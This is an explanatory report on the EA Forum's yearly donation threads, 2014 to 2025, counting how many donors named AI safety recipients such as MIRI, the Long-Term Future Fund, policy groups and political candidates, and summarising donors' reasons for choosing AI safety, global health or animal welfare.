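# The Effective Altruism Forum's annual donation threads and what they show about giving to AI safety

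## How the threads began and how they changed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and time. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs its main discussion site, the EA Forum. Near the end of most recent years, someone has opened a donation thread there, a post under which individual donors say where they gave and sometimes why. The known threads cover 2014 and every year from 2019 to 2025. Many of the gifts go to global health or animal welfare. Some go to an AI safety recipient, meaning an organisation, project, person or political candidate that a donor funds to reduce risks from AI.

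Commenters write for people who already know the vocabulary. Many have taken the 10% Pledge, a promise to Giving What We Can (GWWC) to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many give through EA Funds, a set of pooled funds whose managers choose the grants. One of these, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), makes many of its grants in AI safety. It appeals to longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among effective altruism's largest donors. Its Future Fund made large grants to longtermist projects in 2022 and stopped when FTX went bankrupt that November.

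*Where are you donating this year, and why?* (Lizka and MichaelA, 2022) opened that same month. Twelve days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the user OllieBase commented in the thread. OllieBase had taken the pledge and gave about 10% of income every month through EA Funds. The donations were split five ways: 40% to the LTFF, 40% to a fund for the movement's own infrastructure, 10% to animal welfare, and 5% each to global health and to the charity evaluator GiveWell. OllieBase added that the split might change, then asked, "has anything important happened recently?"

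The threads also mention a few ways to put off choosing a recipient. In a donor lottery, people pool their money, and each person's chance of directing the whole sum equals their share of it. A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account for money already committed to charity, from which the donor recommends grants later. Investing to give means investing a donation budget now to donate a larger sum later.

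### From blog posts to a yearly custom

In 2013, before the threads began, a number of people in the movement wrote blog posts explaining where they were giving. The next year a user whom commenters call Ben brought the practice to the Forum with *Where are you giving and why?*, which invited people to post their plans and reasons, "either completed or in-progress". The replies read like a conversation among people who know each other. One donor argued step by step for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Even this first thread had a one-line entry, "I'm donating to CFAR" (the Center for Applied Rationality), and when somebody asked for the reasons, nobody answered.

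There are no known threads from 2015 to 2018. When the user weeatquince started one in 2019, they explained the idea from scratch and offered to repeat it the next year if people found it useful, which suggests that the threads were not yet a yearly custom. MichaelA posted the 2020 thread, and there has been one every year since. Lizka hosted *Where are you donating this year, and why?* (2023), and Toby Tremlett, who runs events on the Forum, hosted the two most recent threads, *Donation Celebration Post* (2024) and *Where did you donate this year?* (2025).

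| Year | Opened | Host | Title or subject | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Late in the year | "Ben" | *Where are you giving and why?* | – |
| 2019 | Late in the year | weeatquince | Open thread on donation plans | – |
| 2020 | Before 1 December | MichaelA | *Where are you donating in 2020 and why?* | – |
| 2021 | Late in the year | Aaron Gertler | Open thread on donations in 2021 | – |
| 2022 | 23 November | Lizka and MichaelA | *Where are you donating this year, and why?* | 151 |
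| 2023 | About 21 November | Lizka | *Where are you donating this year, and why?* | – |
| 2024 | 23 December | Tremlett | *Donation Celebration Post* | 48 |
| 2025 | 15 December | Tremlett | *Where did you donate this year?* | 33 |

Points are readers' votes on each post, taken from archived copies. A dash means no total was recorded. The drop after 2022 is only weak evidence of declining interest, because the last two posts went up close to Christmas and a banner on the homepage drew attention away from them.

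As of 5 December 2026 no thread for this year has appeared. Given when the last two opened, that means little.

### What the hosts asked for

In 2019 weeatquince asked donors to post a short account of their plans, mainly so that others could criticize the plans, and promised to comment on at least the first half dozen. People who did not want criticism could still post.

MichaelA softened this in 2020, and the hosts reused the new text with small changes through 2023. Lizka and MichaelA wrote in 2022 that commenting might bring a donor useful feedback, help readers form better plans of their own, and keep people inspired to give. The hosts still welcomed feedback unless the donor had ruled it out, and they reminded commenters to be kind. Feedback sometimes influenced how people gave. One donor in *Where are you donating this year, and why?* reported giving larger sums to fewer organisations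 than in 2022, "based on feedback on last year's thread".

In 2024, Tremlett instead put a banner on the Forum's homepage where people who had finished donating could leave a heart and a comment, and the thread collected copies of those comments. He still invited longer explanations, and a few people wrote them. In 2025 he again asked people to post after they had completed their donations. The timing matters as much as the small space for comments, because readers can persuade a donor to change plans in November, but the donor has usually given the money by late December.

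Fifty people posted entries in the 2025 thread, and only about nine gave any reason for choosing a recipient. Comparing a long entry with a short one is the easiest way to see how much the short ones leave out.

In 2023 Vasco Grilo wrote that 97% of his donations for the year had gone to the LTFF some months earlier, and explained at length why he had become less confident in that choice. Blog posts by the philosopher David Thorstad had made him less ready to defer to the movement's leading figures. He also kept finding lower risks in his own analyses than the ones he had relied on. For example, he expected 12.9 million famine deaths from the climatic effects of nuclear war before 2050, about 2% of the figure implied by Luisa Rodriguez's earlier work. He later added that if he were donating then, he would choose animal welfare instead. Readers of *Where are you donating this year, and why?*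 can follow his links and dispute his numbers. On the banner, the same donation might have appeared only as "LTFF", and anyone counting entries would have taken it as a sign of confidence in the fund, even though his confidence was falling.

In 2019, weeatquince opened the thread with a detailed plan, including open questions, and asked for criticism. In 2025, weeatquince's whole comment under Tremlett's post was "UK political animal welfare work". Without an organisation, sum or reason, readers had nothing specific to criticise.

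People who write little in the threads may still have thought carefully about their giving. In 2022, under the post by Lizka and MichaelA, the user bruce listed three global health charities and a local women's refuge without explanation. The list alone would have made him look like a donor with no interest in the long-term future. Three minutes later another user asked how he had decided, and within the hour bruce had written several paragraphs. He explained that he spent his working time on speculative projects with potentially high payoffs and wanted his money to have measurable effects with quick feedback. Later comments in the exchange showed that those projects included moderating a panel on AI safety.

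Some of the reasoning also moved to other pages. OscarD named two recipients in 2024 and linked to a separate essay on five years of donating. CEA staff published their own choices as a post in December 2024, which EA Forum's *Giving Season 2024* lists at 87 points. The following year, Forum staff ran a "Why I donate" week from 8 to 14 December. The EA Forum description of the week asked for the personal and philosophical motivations behind giving, not for reasons to prefer one recipient over another. The week's discussion thread drew three comments, according to EA Forum's *Giving Season 2025*, though several people wrote full posts. Anyone who reads only the donation threads after 2023 will therefore underestimate how much donors explained their giving.

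### The season around the thread

Giving season is the last weeks of the year, when many people make their donations. Forum staff began to build a programme around it in 2023, when *EA Forum plans for Giving Season 2023* (2023) announced a donation election and weekly themes. By 2025 the programme filled seven weeks. *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (Tremlett, 2025) scheduled a week on funding strategy from 10 November, followed by Marginal Funding Week, the Donation Election, "Why I donate" week and, from 15 December, the banner. The thread, which donors had once used to work out what to do, now came at the end of the programme.

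Marginal Funding Week is named after the marginal donation, which is the next sum given, judged by what it adds to the money a recipient already has or will get anyway. During the week, organisations post what they would do with more funds. Individual donors need this information more than any other but can rarely find it, since it is hard to tell from a charity's past successes whether another $5,000 would change anything.

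Under the rules in EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)*, an organisation could stand only if it had posted during Marginal Funding Week and either was a registered charity in the US or UK or had a fiscal sponsor. Forum users donated to a shared fund, with CEA matching the first $5,000, and then ranked the candidates. Only people whose accounts predated the announcement could vote. Tremlett had explained that kind of rule in 2024, saying that he wanted to learn which organisations users thought would do the most with extra money, and that a candidate with a large following could distort the result.

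The donation pots have been small. *Toby Tremlett's Quick takes* (2023) put that year's pot at around $30,000 in early December. *Donation Election 2025 winners* (2025) reports that 314 people voted and 44 donated. It also reports that three winners shared about $15,200, and that none of them was an AI safety organisation.

Tremlett argued in November 2024 that the pot understates the season's effect on donations, because people who read an organisation's post may give to it directly. He pointed to survey answers and to voters' comments crediting particular posts with changing their donations. In October 2025 he reported that, by CEA's calculation, organisations that posted during the 2024 season raised between $130,000 and $150,000 as a result.

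That estimate comes from CEA, which runs the events, and it depends on a judgment about which gifts would not have happened otherwise. Even if the estimate is right, the sum is modest. Two people in the 2025 thread, vsrinivas and Zach Stein-Perlman, reported giving just under $120,000 and $129,000, so either one's donations for the year came close to the total CEA credits to a whole season of posts.

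The 2026 season is under way without the election. In *tobytrem's quick takes*, Tremlett planned a Marginal Funding Week from 16 November and a debate week from 30 November. He said that dropping the election left more room to discuss funding, and that he would give his reasons in a later announcement. Chen (2026) contributed the essay *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* to this year's Funding Strategy Week on 26 November.

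### What a comment can prove

A comment is good evidence that somebody with a Forum account publicly named a recipient on a certain date. If the donor gave reasons, it also shows that those reasons were in circulation. Comments can support a statement such as "at least five donors in 2025 named this organisation", but not one about what share of the movement's money went there. A recipient's absence from a thread does not show that nobody funded it.

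People decide for themselves whether to post, and the format influences who does. In 2024 Jamie Huang saw the celebration banner, regretted having nothing to put on it, and sent ¥100 to a charity to qualify. The user geoffrey, who had paused donations, wrote that the banner would have pushed him to give if he had only been undecided or procrastinating. The user Jason apologised for being "a bit of a downer" before speaking up for people who had given less than they hoped. These comments, all under Tremlett's post, suggest that a celebration draws out people with something to celebrate, whereas the older threads also had room for donors who were undecided or holding their money back.

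Amounts are optional, and most people leave them out. Of the 50 people who posted in 2025, four stated sums of money, totaling roughly $290,000. About 85% of that came from vsrinivas and Stein-Perlman, so a total by cause would mostly reflect those two donors' preferences. Others gave percentages, but of different things. One donor used a percentage of pretax salary, and another divided up a 10% pledge without saying how much money it was.

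Donors also disagree about what counts as a donation. Most of what MaxRa reported in 2024 was payment he had declined for taking part in hiring rounds at organisations working to reduce AI risk. Declining it may well have helped them, but it is not the same as sending them money. Counting donors takes some care too, since Ulf Graf posted nearly the same list twice in the 2025 thread.

Nobody at the Forum checks the donations people report. Public filings might confirm part of what a donor reports giving to US election campaigns, but for most other entries the comment is the only public record. Comments from before 2024 may also describe donations people had only planned, because the hosts invited them to post those too. In 2022, for example, Joel Becker wrote under the post by Lizka and MichaelA that he planned to hold most of his money back for professional contacts whom the FTX collapse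 might affect, or else to donate the following year. The thread does not show where the money went.

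## Which AI safety recipients donors named

In the eight known threads, donors posted 226 entries about a year's giving, and 19 name an AI safety recipient. Five more mention AI safety without naming a recipient. Most of the others describe gifts to global health or animal welfare.

This report's own counts come from reading each thread in full. A donor is anyone who said in an entry or a reply what they had done or planned to do with that year's donations, even if they chose to save the money. Each donor counts once per thread, in the leftmost column that fits. A recipient counts as AI safety if it works mainly on risks from AI, or if the donor gave to it because of those risks. A broad fund is one whose managers spread money across long-term or catastrophic risks, such as the LTFF or Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund.

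| Year | Donors | Named an AI safety recipient | AI safety, no name given | Broad fund only | Borderline recipient only | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 2019 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2020 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2021 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 2022 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 32 |
| 2023 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 2024 | 57 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 44 |
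| 2025 | 50 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33 |

Another reader's count might differ from any of these totals by one or two, because some people mention their giving only in passing. The 2024 figure includes five people who named no recipient, one of whom had paused donations.

Eight donors named an AI safety recipient in 2025, up from four in 2024, even though the 2025 thread was slightly smaller. This increase is weak evidence of a trend. Two of the eight count only because they named Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity that works on other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The 2025 share, 8 of 50 donors, was also barely larger than the 2020 share, 3 of 22.

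The rise is less steep if the count also includes donors who gave to AI safety without naming a recipient and those who gave only through a broad fund. This wider count covers 7 of 40 donors in 2022, 6 of 27 in 2023, 10 of 57 in 2024 and 14 of 50 in 2025. So part of the change is that donors who cared about the long-term future became more likely to choose a recipient themselves.

### Research institutes and the Long-Term Future Fund, 2014 to 2022

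The 2014 donors who worried about humanity's long-term survival favored research institutes. One gave to MIRI. Another, in *Where are you giving and why?*, planned to give 10% of their 2015 salary to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge because they thought its academic standing could raise the profile of the whole field. This donor did not mention AI, so CSER is one of the borderline cases. They had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (which closed in 2024) and thought they might give to it again.

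A third commenter compared how much the two main options needed money. As far as they knew, MIRI had large reserves, so a donor might reasonably wait for MIRI to publish its growth plans before giving, while CSER could certainly use more.

When the threads resumed in 2019, the LTFF had become the usual choice for this kind of donor. Two of the seven people in weeatquince's thread gave to it, and none of the seven named an AI safety organisation. Linch gave the LTFF almost all of a donation slightly above 10% of income. Louis_Dixon gave it 35% of their payroll donations for three months, then switched to two organisations that work on several kinds of global catastrophe.

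The following year, three of the 22 donors in MichaelA's (2020) thread, *Where are you donating in 2020 and why?*, named AI safety recipients. JoshuaFox continued a regular contribution to MIRI but wondered whether its approach to openness made it less effective. G Gordon Worley III still supported MIRI but had cut back because it now seemed less neglected. Worley's new funding, $5,000 with more to follow, was for AI Safety Support, a small group that had struggled to get grants from established funders. Mathieu Putz gave $10 to Ought, an AI research non-profit, through an offer that increased the donation to $35.

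Putz acknowledged putting little thought into a gift of that size. In the same thread, GMcGowan reported giving £35,000, including £31,500 to the LTFF. The table lists Putz as naming an AI safety recipient and GMcGowan as using a broad fund, though GMcGowan very probably funded more AI safety work.

In the next thread, *Where are you donating in 2021, and why?* (Gertler, 2021), no one clearly named an AI safety recipient or the LTFF. JoshYou had become fairly concerned about existential risk from AI but did not know enough about where to give, and put most of the year's money into a donor lottery. SimonM gave 7,000 Swiss francs to Pour Demain, a new Swiss policy group whose subjects included AI safety and pandemics. The thread had only 11 donors, so one more comment could have changed this result.

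The LTFF reached its high point in 2022, when five of the 40 donors under Lizka and MichaelA's post named it, although one of them, finm, was still considering nine options. Two of 27 donors named it in 2023, two of 57 in 2024 and one of 50 in 2025. Davidmanheim was the only donor in the 2022 thread to name an AI safety organisation, MIRI, and the gift was small.

Donors named MIRI more often than any other AI safety organisation, with six naming it across five threads, but its work changed over that time. In 2014 it mainly did mathematical research on how to make a highly capable AI system safe. In 2018 it stopped publishing most of its new research by default, which is probably what troubled JoshuaFox. By 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, so the donor who named it in 2025 was backing different work from the donor who argued for it in 2014. Ought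 also changed when it spun out its main product, the research assistant Elicit, as a company in 2023.

### Policy groups and training programmes, 2023 and 2024

Both donors who named an AI safety recipient in Lizka's 2023 thread chose policy work relevant to their own countries. Joseph_Chu gave to AI Governance & Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), which talks to Canadian politicians and media. They thought even a small donation would matter because the group was small, and disclosed that they took part in its online discussions. PabloAMC donated through a Spanish charity to pay for recommendations on the European Union AI Act's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Spain was to try the scheme first.

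In 2024 four donors named seven AI safety organisations between them. The user adnhw listed three:

- MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers
- the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which does research and advocacy
- the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy think tank

Simon Newstead also gave to CAIS, and to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Charlie_Guthmann expected to fund Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, and Horizon, which places technology experts in US government. MaxRa had declined payments from organisations including Horizon and MIRI, so counting only money sent would leave three donors instead of four.

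The fifth AI safety donor in Tremlett's 2024 thread, Ben_West, had not yet chosen a recipient. He had put about half of his income into a donor-advised fund and expected to spend most of it on AI safety work that made sense if artificial general intelligence was at most five years away.

Newstead posted in every thread from 2021 to 2025, so the threads show how one donor's giving changed. In 2021 the largest gift was $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. The 2022 list included new charities for family planning and mental health. In 2023 Newstead moved toward existential risk and expected to give 16,000 to "AI safety / long term future", then 14,000 to a similar category in 2024. By 2025 most of the money was going to groups concerned with digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences of their own, or with how AI affects animals. Newstead appears in the AI safety column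 for that year only because Good Ancestors got part of a final $1,000.

Other donors moved in different directions. Joseph_Chu's 2024 list included no AI safety organisation, and PabloAMC gave mostly to the Against Malaria Foundation that year. In 2024 dan.pandori named only GiveWell, then a year later added AI safety organisations at 3% of pretax salary, compared with 15% for GiveWell. The people who name AI safety recipients change a good deal from year to year, which the column totals don't show.

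### Political candidates in 2025

In Tremlett's 2025 thread, eight donors named an AI safety recipient, and four of them named Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state bill on frontier AI safety. Leaving aside the LTFF, no other AI safety recipient in any thread was named by more than two donors in one year.

Zach Stein-Perlman gave by far the most, $129,000, which was more than 100% of Stein-Perlman's income. The money went to Bores, Scott Wiener and other AI safety work in US politics. Wiener, a California state senator who wrote the state's best-known AI safety bills, was also running for Congress. The two campaigns could have received at most $14,000 of the total, because the federal limit for that cycle was $3,500 per donor to each candidate for the primary and the same again for the general election. Stein-Perlman did not say in the comment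 who received the rest.

The other three donors did not state amounts. Alex Semendinger listed recipients by size of donation, with Bores second, after the EA Animal Welfare Fund and ahead of Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for very capable AI. Aaron Bergman named Bores and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Alu017 included the Bores campaign in a list of organisations working on AI and animals. All three also gave to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. All four donors posted before voting took place in either race.

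Donors had given to politicians before, but not mainly because of AI. In 2020 Ardenlk gave most of a year's pledge to Joe Biden's campaign and its allies, citing AI as one of several problems where US leadership mattered. In 2022 quinn reported giving the legal maximum to Carrick Flynn, a candidate with ties to effective altruism. In 2023 Lizka estimated that a gift to one unnamed campaign was worth about as much as a gift to the LTFF. In 2025, for the first time, several donors independently backed the same candidate and at least two of them described the gift as AI safety giving.

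The remaining recipients were more familiar. Ondřej_Kubů gave to MIRI and to CAIS's policy fund. Falk Lieder's whole entry was "Forethought". MichaelDello gave Good Ancestors $10,000, all of their post-tax income above $59,000 for the financial year. Three more donors gave to AI safety without naming recipients. One of them, Julia_Wise, gave mostly to projects on AI risk policy and communications. The 2025 entries lean strongly toward influencing governments and public opinion. Only MIRI, Forethought and perhaps some of the unnamed organisations were doing research that a 2014 donor would have seen as the main reason to give to AI safety, and by 2025 MIRI had made research its lowest priority.

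### Borderline recipients

Some recipients work partly on risks from AI, or on questions about AI that have little to do with its dangers to people. The table below counts each donor once per thread in which they named the recipient.

| Recipient | Donors | Why it is borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Groups working on digital minds, or on AI and animals | 3 in 2024, 4 in 2025 | Concerned mainly with the welfare of AI systems or animals |
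| Center on Long-Term Risk | 1 each in 2020, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025 | Tries to prevent extreme future suffering, partly through AI research |
| Lightcone or LessWrong | 2 in 2024, 3 in 2025 | Hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, among other subjects |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | 2 in 2021, 1 in 2024 | Studies future suffering in general |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 1 in 2019, 1 in 2020 | Covers many kinds of catastrophe |
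| CSER | 1 in 2014 | Covers many kinds of catastrophe |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 1 in 2014 | Teaches reasoning skills |
| Pour Demain | 1 in 2021 | Works on several policy subjects |
| RAND, for emerging risks | 1 in 2024 | Covers risks besides AI |

Counting all of these as AI safety would add at most three donors to any year's total on the wider measure, which already includes anyone who also gave to AI safety or used a broad fund. It would have a larger effect on the amount of money counted. In 2021 SimonM gave 40,000 Swiss francs to the Center for Reducing Suffering. In 2025 Newstead gave $26,000 to digital minds and AI-and-animals groups, more than any donor except Stein-Perlman reported giving to AI safety that year.

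### How the Donation Elections compare

The Forum's Donation Elections are a partial check on the threads, because several hundred people voted each year and voting took much less effort than writing about one's giving. No organisation devoted to AI safety has won. The EA Animal Welfare Fund won a share of the pot in all three elections.

| Year | Voters | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | Rethink Priorities, Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubated Charities Fund, EA Animal Welfare Fund |
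| 2024 | 485 | Rethink Priorities, EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project |
| 2025 | 314 | EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project, Against Malaria Foundation |

The list of winners makes support for AI safety look weaker than it was. In 2023, voters divided points among 24 candidates, and the lowest scorer dropped out each round until three remained. The LTFF began in second place, with 10% of all points, and was the last candidate to drop out. MIRI began with 3%, and 11% of voters gave it points. Candidates focused on reducing large-scale risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, together took 22% of the points.

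In 2024 voters ranked the candidates. In each round the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes was eliminated, and its ballots went to the voters' next choices. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, reached the last six. Tremlett (2024) reported in *2024 Donation Election Results* that it was the first choice of 43 voters, compared with 36 for the Shrimp Welfare Project and 32 for Rethink Priorities. The latter two won because more voters ranked them somewhere on their ballots and they gained votes as other candidates were eliminated.

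PauseAI US also had determined opponents. OscarD looked at the 44 people who had ranked every candidate and found that ten put it last, twice as many as for any other organisation. These unusually thorough voters may not resemble the rest, but the posts listed in EA Forum's *Donation Election* also suggest opposition. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, published an appeal for votes on 22 November, and the next day another user asked for criticisms of the organisation and got 71 comments.

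About 9% of the 2024 voters put PauseAI US first. A similar share of donors in that year's thread, 5 of 57, gave to AI safety, though the two figures measure different things and other AI safety candidates may also have had first-choice votes. Nobody in the thread named PauseAI, but at least one Forum user funded it. MichaelDickens, who in 2020 had invested his whole donation budget to give later, wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that he had given to both PauseAI US and PauseAI Global in 2024. A count of the thread leaves him out, although his post on his 2024 donations had 181 points and 73 comments, far more attention than the thread received.

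In 2025, animal welfare was popular in both the donation thread and the election. At least 25 of the thread's 50 donors gave to that cause, and nine named the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which won the largest share in the election. The fund received $6,693.75 and the other two winners received $4,259.66 each, according to *Donation Election 2025 winners*. *Meet the Candidates* (Tremlett and Valerie, 2025) grouped the candidates by cause for easier reading, but they all competed for the same three places, so an AI safety group had to beat the most popular animal and global health charities to win anything.

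The clearest change in the 2025 thread was that more donors named Bores than any other AI safety recipient. The election could not have registered this change because the EA Forum's eligibility rules kept political campaigns off the ballot.

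## Why donors chose AI safety or another cause

Few of the donors who explained themselves denied that AI could be dangerous. They disagreed more often about what another donation would achieve.

### The 2014 case for MIRI

The donor who chose MIRI in *Where are you giving and why?* gave the reasons as a short chain of claims:

1. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is possible and reasonably likely in the medium term.
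2. It would be very powerful.
3. Unless its builders take careful steps, it will probably be unfriendly. It would not hate people, but it could use the atoms they are made of for its own purposes.
4. A friendly AI that promoted human values would be very good.
5. Giving to MIRI is one of the best ways to bring this about, because no other organisation is fully focused on the problem.

The donor added that a friendly AI might be worth building even without the danger in the third step, because it could stop human values from drifting so far that nothing of value was left.

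Only the fifth step is about where to send money, and it is the weakest. If MIRI really was alone, then people were neglecting the problem, but that doesn't show that MIRI's research could solve it or that MIRI needed more money. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI had large reserves, which was a reason to doubt the need. That commenter's first choice was Effective Altruism Outreach, a group they were involved with, but their involvement doesn't change the point about reserves.

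By 2020 the claim that MIRI stood alone had also weakened. That year G Gordon Worley gave less to MIRI and funded a smaller group, applying much the same test as the 2014 donor to a field that had grown. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) reviewed 28 groups relevant to AI policy and ranked MIRI fifth, partly because it had over 100 times as much money as PauseAI.

### Whether another donation still mattered

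In 2022 donors had a similar argument about longtermist work as a whole. In a comment on Lizka and MichaelA's post, Vasco Grilo explained why he was giving to the LTFF. Drawing on a talk by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, he argued that long-term effects account for most of any intervention's expected value, and that people can improve those effects more by aiming at them directly.

Another commenter had heard grantmakers say that every longtermist project good enough to fund was already getting money, and that the field lacked talented people and new organisations. If so, an extra donation to the LTFF might sit unused, and might not even free up another funder's money to go elsewhere. The commenter therefore leaned towards causes with nearer-term benefits, even if longtermist work was better overall.

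Grilo replied that the longtermist bar might still be higher than the global health bar. He had estimated the marginal cost-effectiveness of longtermist and catastrophic-risk work at 3.95 and that of global health at 0.431, a ratio of about nine. His comment gives no unit for either number and links to another post for the estimate.

The ratio can guide a donor only if the next dollar pays for additional work, which the other commenter doubted. It also requires a single scale for comparing a child saved from malaria with a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a separate Forum estimate, compares causes by counting only people and animals alive now. It puts the cost of saving the equivalent of one human life at roughly $375 through preventing an AI catastrophe, $450 through animal welfare and $4,500 through global health. On these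 rough estimates, AI safety is twelve times as cost-effective as global health but only slightly more cost-effective than animal welfare.

Grilo largely agreed that longtermist work was short of people, but concluded that donors should pay to bring more people in. He pointed out that many Long-Term Future Fund grants already did this. That quarter's grants included a workshop in Philadelphia, support for someone finishing a master's degree, and six months of self-study in machine learning. This is a good answer to the claim that there was nothing left to fund, although training researchers takes time.

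The grantmakers' remark may also have been out of date by then, since FTX had just collapsed. FGH, a user in the same thread, knew people who had recommended grants for FTX and whose proposals had not been funded.

Some donors in Lizka's 2023 thread also doubted the value of extra money. One chose animal charities partly because work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, seemed much less short of funds. Another put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2–8%, was unsure that AI safety groups spent extra money well, and complained of "non-trivial levels of grift".

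### Working on AI, giving elsewhere

Several people who work on AI risk or other long-term problems give most of their money to global health or animals. MvK, who works on AI governance, reported donating about $46,600 in 2023, roughly 75% of their post-tax income, and $27,846 in 2024. Most of the money went to global health in both years. MvK described this as hedging, because the donations will still have helped someone if the work on AI comes to nothing.

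Another donor in the 2023 thread was "bothered by the strong possibility that my career efforts will benefit nobody" and wanted to do at least some good along the way. The user bruce had taken a similar view in 2022, accepting a cost of about $100 per year of healthy life in return for measurable results. When Grilo pressed him, he said it was not clear that paying for YouTube videos on AI alignment, or for longtermist researchers, did more good than preventing malaria.

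Ardenlk had a different reason in 2022: they worked mostly on the long-run future but guessed that their money did more good for animals. Even without hedging, a person can do the most good by working in one field and donating to another if the first is short of people and the second is short of money.

Some donors considered how their giving would look to outsiders. In 2022 quinn gave $2,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, partly to have an example of doing good that did not require explaining a "300 IQ plan". The 2023 donor who worried about benefiting nobody argued that longtermist spending had sometimes backfired and damaged the movement's reputation. The donor concluded that people who work on longtermism should keep supporting charities backed by randomised trials, so that others trust their motives.

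Another donor in that thread saw their job as a larger contribution than their donations. They worked on AI risk for less than half of what they could have earned as a software engineer, and donated about $6,500, mostly to animal welfare and global health.

tlevin (2024), in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, tried to persuade people like these to give within their own field. According to *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, tlevin worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field that has since become Coefficient Giving. The post gives tlevin's personal views, and several senior colleagues had argued with tlevin about them. It lists kinds of work where small donors can add something that large funders cannot:

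- groups that do better work, or keep more independence, with a wider mix of funders
- events, projects and career changes that need money quickly
- political campaigns, where the law limits the size of each donation
- areas that major funders have decided to avoid

People who work on AI risk hear about such openings from colleagues and are better placed than most donors to judge them. They don't use that advantage when they give elsewhere.

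tlevin suggested that donors who want to hedge, show good faith or keep up their morale should work out how large a donation those aims require, then give the rest to AI safety. As for spreading bets, tlevin thought it made more sense for a whole movement than for one person. Few people would take several part-time jobs in different causes instead of building expertise in one, and tlevin thought the same reasoning applied to an individual's donations.

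This answers the argument from credibility well, because even a modest donation to a malaria charity shows some good faith. It works less well for someone who fears having helped nobody, because if they give to AI safety, their career and their donations both depend on AI safety work succeeding.

Thomas Larsen had asked in 2022 why people with small sums split them instead of giving everything to the best charity. Neel Nanda replied that donors can identify the best charity only very roughly, so splitting reduces their impact only a little and makes giving more satisfying. That defence is weaker for the people tlevin was addressing, who know the field well enough that splitting would reduce their impact more.

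A few entries in Tremlett's 2025 thread fit tlevin's list. The user cb gave to small, time-sensitive AI safety projects, though less than to animal welfare and GiveWell. Aaron Bergman chose Lightcone as the most underfunded organisation he could think of, and linked this to Coefficient Giving's decision to stop funding the rationality community. The donations to Alex Bores's campaign also fit.

### Donors who posted in several years

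More donors reported giving to AI safety in 2025 than in 2024, but the increase came more from different people posting than from regular donors changing their minds. Eleven of the 2025 donors gave to AI safety, counting those who named no recipient. Only two of them, Simon Newstead and dan.pandori, had also posted donations in the 2021, 2022 or 2024 thread, and only dan.pandori reported giving more to AI safety than the year before.

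Newstead's own giving changed a great deal:

| Year | Global health and wellbeing | Animals | AI safety and the long-term future | Digital minds, or AI and animals | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,500 | $3,500 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $10,000 | $2,000 | – | – | $2,000 |
| 2023 | $4,000 | $9,000 | $16,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | $4,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 | – | – |
| 2025 | – | $7,000 | – | $26,000 | $1,000 |

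Newstead didn't name a currency in 2023 or 2024, so the table's amounts for those years are assumed to be in US dollars. The table leaves out money for Newstead's own projects, including $22,000 for a coaching app in 2022.

In Gertler's 2021 thread, Newstead explained giving most of the money to a proven organisation, the Against Malaria Foundation, and smaller amounts to promising new ones. Newstead planned to split most of the next year's donations between global health and longtermist projects, but in 2022 the only longtermist money was part of a $2,000 gift to a mixed fund. Newstead made the shift in 2023, citing growing concern and "seemingly accelerating timelines", meaning powerful AI seemed likely to arrive sooner. Newstead gave no reason for choosing digital minds in 2025.

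Grilo moved away from AI safety. After giving 97% of his donations to the LTFF, he described doubts about nuclear and climate risk. In 2023 he also questioned whether it would necessarily be bad for advanced AI to take control from humanity, and doubted that low spending on the worst catastrophes showed neglect. If the probability density of a catastrophe killing *x* people is proportional to *x*^−(α+1), multiplying it by the number of deaths gives *x*^−α, which he took as a starting point for how much to spend on catastrophes of each size. With his figure of α = 1.6 for wars, a war 1,000 times as deadly would merit about 0.0016% as much spending. The formula covers only the people killed, whereas much of the longtermist case is about later generations who would never exist. Grilo accepted that worse catastrophes deserved some extra weight, but thought that saving lives in normal times probably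 did more for the long-term future.

The following June, in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) challenged his own earlier view that reducing this risk has astronomical value. Reducing extinction risk has astronomical value only if it makes an astronomically good future more likely. Grilo argued that reducing the risk might mostly replace worlds of almost no value with slightly better ones.

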